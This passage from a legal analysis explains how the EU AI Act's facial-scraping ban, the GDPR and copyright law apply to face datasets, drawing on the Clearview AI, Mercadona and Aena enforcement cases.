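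CommonPool also complicates the exemption for databases that existed before the ban. Its curators released a table of links with a script that downloads the pictures, so each new user scrapes the web again. Someone who runs the script today cannot rely on the dataset's April 2023 release date alone. The download may not count as AI scraping, however, because the script follows a fixed list and the curators ran the face detector years earlier.

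## Enforcement so far and the other law that applies to face datasets

A facial image dataset that falls outside the Act's narrow scraping ban can still be unlawful under other EU law. According to the European Commission, Article 5(8) of the Act leaves existing prohibitions in other EU legislation in force. The July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also confirms that the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two narrow exceptions.

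The GDPR can forbid some uses of facial recognition on its own. The Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona installed facial recognition in its shops to spot people with criminal convictions or restraining orders, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Mercadona S.A*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines. Spain's data protection authority fined the chain €2.52 million in July 2021, before the AI Act existed. The Act's bans would probably not cover such a system today, because Mercadona was looking for particular people, not scraping strangers' faces, and the ban on live recognition covers only law enforcement.

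Mercadona's software had to scan every customer to find the few on its list. The regulator found no valid ground for processing that biometric data, according to *Spanish DPA fines supermarket chain*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. The regulator also criticised Mercadona's risk assessment for overlooking the shops' employees.

Consent alone is not enough either. Spain in English (2025) reports that the same regulator fined the airport operator Aena about €10 million over facial recognition at boarding. Aena maintains that passengers gave informed and voluntary consent. The regulator objected that Aena had neither carried out a valid impact assessment beforehand nor shown that it needed biometric data to identify passengers. An employer who photographs 850 consenting staff for face-operated doors could meet the same objection, and employees may not feel free to refuse.

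### When face images are personal or biometric data

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. The French data protection authority (CNIL) applied that definition to photographs in its decision against Clearview AI, *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022). A picture is personal data if someone could recognise the person in it, for example by comparing it with a named picture held elsewhere.

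The GDPR protects people who are identifiable as well as those already identified, so replacing names with numbers does not normally take a dataset outside it. The European Commission's guidelines exempt training sets from the AI Act's scraping ban if the people in them are "not identified". A dataset that labels 40 pictures of one person "7312" instead of using their name could therefore fall outside the ban and still consist entirely of personal data.

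An ordinary photograph is not automatically biometric data. Recognition software turns a photograph into a numerical code called a template. The CNIL distinguishes the template from the picture and counts the template as biometric data. A folder of 5,000 portraits contains personal data. Running recognition software over it also creates 5,000 templates, and Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using them to identify people unless one of its exceptions applies.

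Developers who train recognition models also calculate templates, which raises the same dispute over purpose and capability. The GDPR defines biometric data partly by what the data makes possible, but Article 9 restricts processing it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. A developer can argue that training only teaches a model to tell faces apart, but a regulator could answer that the identity labels single out each person in the set, so it is safer to assume that Article 9 applies.

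If a company outside the EU doesn't offer goods or services to people in the EU, the GDPR applies to it only where its processing relates to monitoring their behaviour. The CNIL found that Clearview's processing did, because each search result linked a person's pictures to the web pages they came from and so amounted to a profile. But the decision also quotes the European Data Protection Board's view that collecting personal data online is not always monitoring. An American laboratory that scrapes faces for training and never looks anyone up would therefore have a better argument than Clearview that the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

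### Finding a legal basis

Anyone who processes personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. For paid volunteers' portraits, consent or a contract is often enough. A scraper has fewer options. The CNIL considered each basis in Clearview's case and found that the people in the pictures had not consented. Four other bases, including a contract and a task in the public interest, did not apply to a company selling a search engine, even if the police were among its customers.

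That left legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if the developer needs it for a genuine interest that people's rights do not outweigh. Clearview's commercial interest fell well short of that test, given how many people were affected and how much the search results could reveal about them. The CNIL also considered people's reasonable expectations. Someone who posts a holiday photograph may expect strangers to see it, but not expect it to end up in facial recognition software that most people have never heard of. Pictures that anyone can view online are still personal data, and there is no general permission to reuse them.

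Processing biometric data also requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. A scraper might invoke the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. That argument is weak when applied to a face database, because other people posted many of the pictures and hardly anyone publishes a biometric template of their own face.

In paragraph 238 of its guidelines, the European Commission concludes that the GDPR offers no legal basis for untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build or expand facial recognition databases. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that data protection authorities had already decided the same. This matters most for developers who avoid the ban on a technicality. A developer who fills a face search engine using a simple script may escape Article 5(1)(e) because the scraping didn't involve AI, but would still have no lawful ground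 for using the faces. The same applies to the owner of a database built before February 2025.

Police forces follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, which permits biometric identification only where it is strictly necessary and legislation authorises it. The think tank doubts that untargeted scraping could meet those conditions.

### Personal data in AI training

A carmaker that scrapes 300,000 faces to train a camera to spot drowsy drivers is in a stronger legal position than Clearview, because it doesn't need templates that identify anyone. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepts that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model on personal data. The developer must identify a lawful interest, show that the data is necessary for the training, and weigh the interest against people's rights. The carmaker could find the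 second step difficult, because it would have to explain why it couldn't use paid volunteers or generated faces instead.

The Board also said that a trained model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people in the training data or extract their data through queries. If the developer trained the model unlawfully and it is not anonymous, its later use may be unlawful too. Deleting the pictures therefore does not necessarily make later use lawful, particularly for a model that has learned to name people. The opinion does not analyse Article 9's special rules for sensitive data, on which developers of face recognition models most need guidance.

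The original AI Act let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, for instance to check whether a system makes more mistakes with one ethnic group. The July 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The permission still applies only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, nobody else receives the sensitive data, and the developer deletes it once the bias is corrected. It could help a company audit its own product, but it does not provide a basis for publishing a benchmark of real faces.

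In November 2025, the European Commission proposed broader changes to the GDPR. One would confirm that AI development can rely on legitimate interest. Another would allow some sensitive data to remain in a training set despite efforts to keep it out, but this would be of little help to a developer who deliberately calculates face templates. The July amendment included neither change.

### What people must learn and may demand

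The GDPR normally requires a developer who takes pictures from the web to tell the people in them who holds their data and why. There is an exception where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Developers of large scraped datasets are likely to invoke it, but they must then take other steps, such as publishing the information. People can also ask for a copy of their data and have it erased if the processing is unlawful.

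These rights can be hard to use. According to the CNIL, one French complainant got an answer from Clearview only after seven letters and more than four months, and the answer was incomplete. The company also limited requests to two a year and to data from the previous 12 months. Another person asked for erasure and got no reply.

Even a cooperative developer may struggle to find one person's pictures in a training set without names. Nobody can search 260 million files by hand, and a developer relying on the training exemption should avoid building a face search. The GDPR does not oblige developers to gather extra information just to identify someone, so in practice the right of access may achieve little. Keeping the web address of each picture would let people find pages they recognise, but would also make the set easier to turn into a search tool.

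### The Clearview fines

The best-known penalties for scraping faces are those against Clearview AI, all imposed under the GDPR. The table draws on the CNIL's decision and on summaries by the Italian and Dutch regulators, which the European Data Protection Board published as *Facial recognition* (2022) and *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

| Country | Date of decision | Fine | Main breaches | Orders |
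|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | No legal basis; unlawful use of biometric data; keeping data too long; failure to inform people | Stop collecting images of people in Italy, erase their data and appoint an EU representative |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | No legal basis; failures on access and erasure; failure to cooperate | Stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and erase what it held |
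| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | No legal basis; unlawful use of biometric data; failure to inform people; ignored access requests | Four orders to end the continuing violations, with further penalties for non-compliance |

The French regulator described the templates as sensitive but did not find a separate breach of Article 9. It did not need to, because Clearview already lacked a legal basis. The regulator ordered Clearview to comply within two months or face a penalty of €100,000 a day. Clearview sent no proof of compliance, and in April 2023 the regulator demanded another €5.2 million (equivalent to 52 days of the penalty), according to the European Data Protection Board's *Facial recognition*.

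Clearview does not appear to have paid the fines. The Austrian privacy group noyb puts them at roughly €100 million, including one from Greece, and accuses the company of ignoring them. It says EU authorities have found no way to enforce them against an American firm. The group is not neutral, since it was behind a complaint against Clearview, but the company's stance is consistent with noyb's account. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable" and denied that the GDPR applied, as reported in Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*.

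Clearview's database has kept growing despite the fines. The CNIL counted more than 20 billion images in 2022, and Clearview claimed more than 60 billion by the time of noyb's complaint.

That complaint asks Austrian prosecutors to pursue the company and its managers under criminal law. noyb announced it on 28 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some violations. Executives in the United States can more easily ignore a European fine than a criminal case that could lead to their arrest on a trip to Europe. But a complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and does not establish that anyone committed a crime.

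Clearview has fought one case in court, over a £7.5 million fine in the United Kingdom, which is no longer in the EU. Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that the Court of Appeal set aside 19 to 21 October 2026 for the hearing. The dispute is about how far UK data protection law reaches a foreign company that serves foreign police forces, so the judgment will not settle anything about the EU's scraping ban.

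### Has anyone enforced the scraping ban?

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a decision or investigation under Article 5(1)(e). An authority may have opened an inquiry without announcing it, and the public record is a poor guide to how many companies still scrape faces.

The ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it apply only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Member states were also slow to name the authorities responsible. The deadline was August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). Regulators have had only four months of full enforcement, which is very little time to open and finish a case.

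Clearview would be the obvious first target, but the AI Act may be harder to apply to it than the GDPR. The GDPR can apply to a foreign company because the people it profiles are in the EU, whereas the AI Act's application depends on where the company offers its system and where customers use the results. If Clearview kept scraping European faces but served only customers elsewhere, the ban might not apply to it. The ban would apply if a European police force used the service.

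### Copyright and generated images

Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the photographer, so the consent of the person pictured to appear in a dataset does not give the developer permission to copy the photograph. A licence from the photographer also does not satisfy the GDPR. EU copyright law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis, unless the copyright owner has reserved that right, and research organisations have a wider exception. An instruction to crawlers in a robots.txt file may count as such a reservation, so obeying it can matter for copyright, but it does not make a crawl "targeted" under the AI Act's scraping ban.

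Article 50 of the AI Act sets transparency duties that apply to generated faces. Since August 2026, AI-generated and altered content has had to carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, and missing labels can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These duties apply to a generator's output and do not affect whether the scraped photographs used to train it are lawful.

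The ban on "nudification" systems began to apply on the same day. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and a companion ban covers child sexual abuse material. Providers break these rules if they supply a system designed to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards, and users break them if they use a system to produce it.

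Neither ban forbids a dataset of faces. The European Parliament and Council list "data cleaning" among the possible safeguards, so the provider of an image generator may need to remove some material from its training data. But the test is what the system can produce, so a provider could meet it with filters on the finished product, without changing the dataset.
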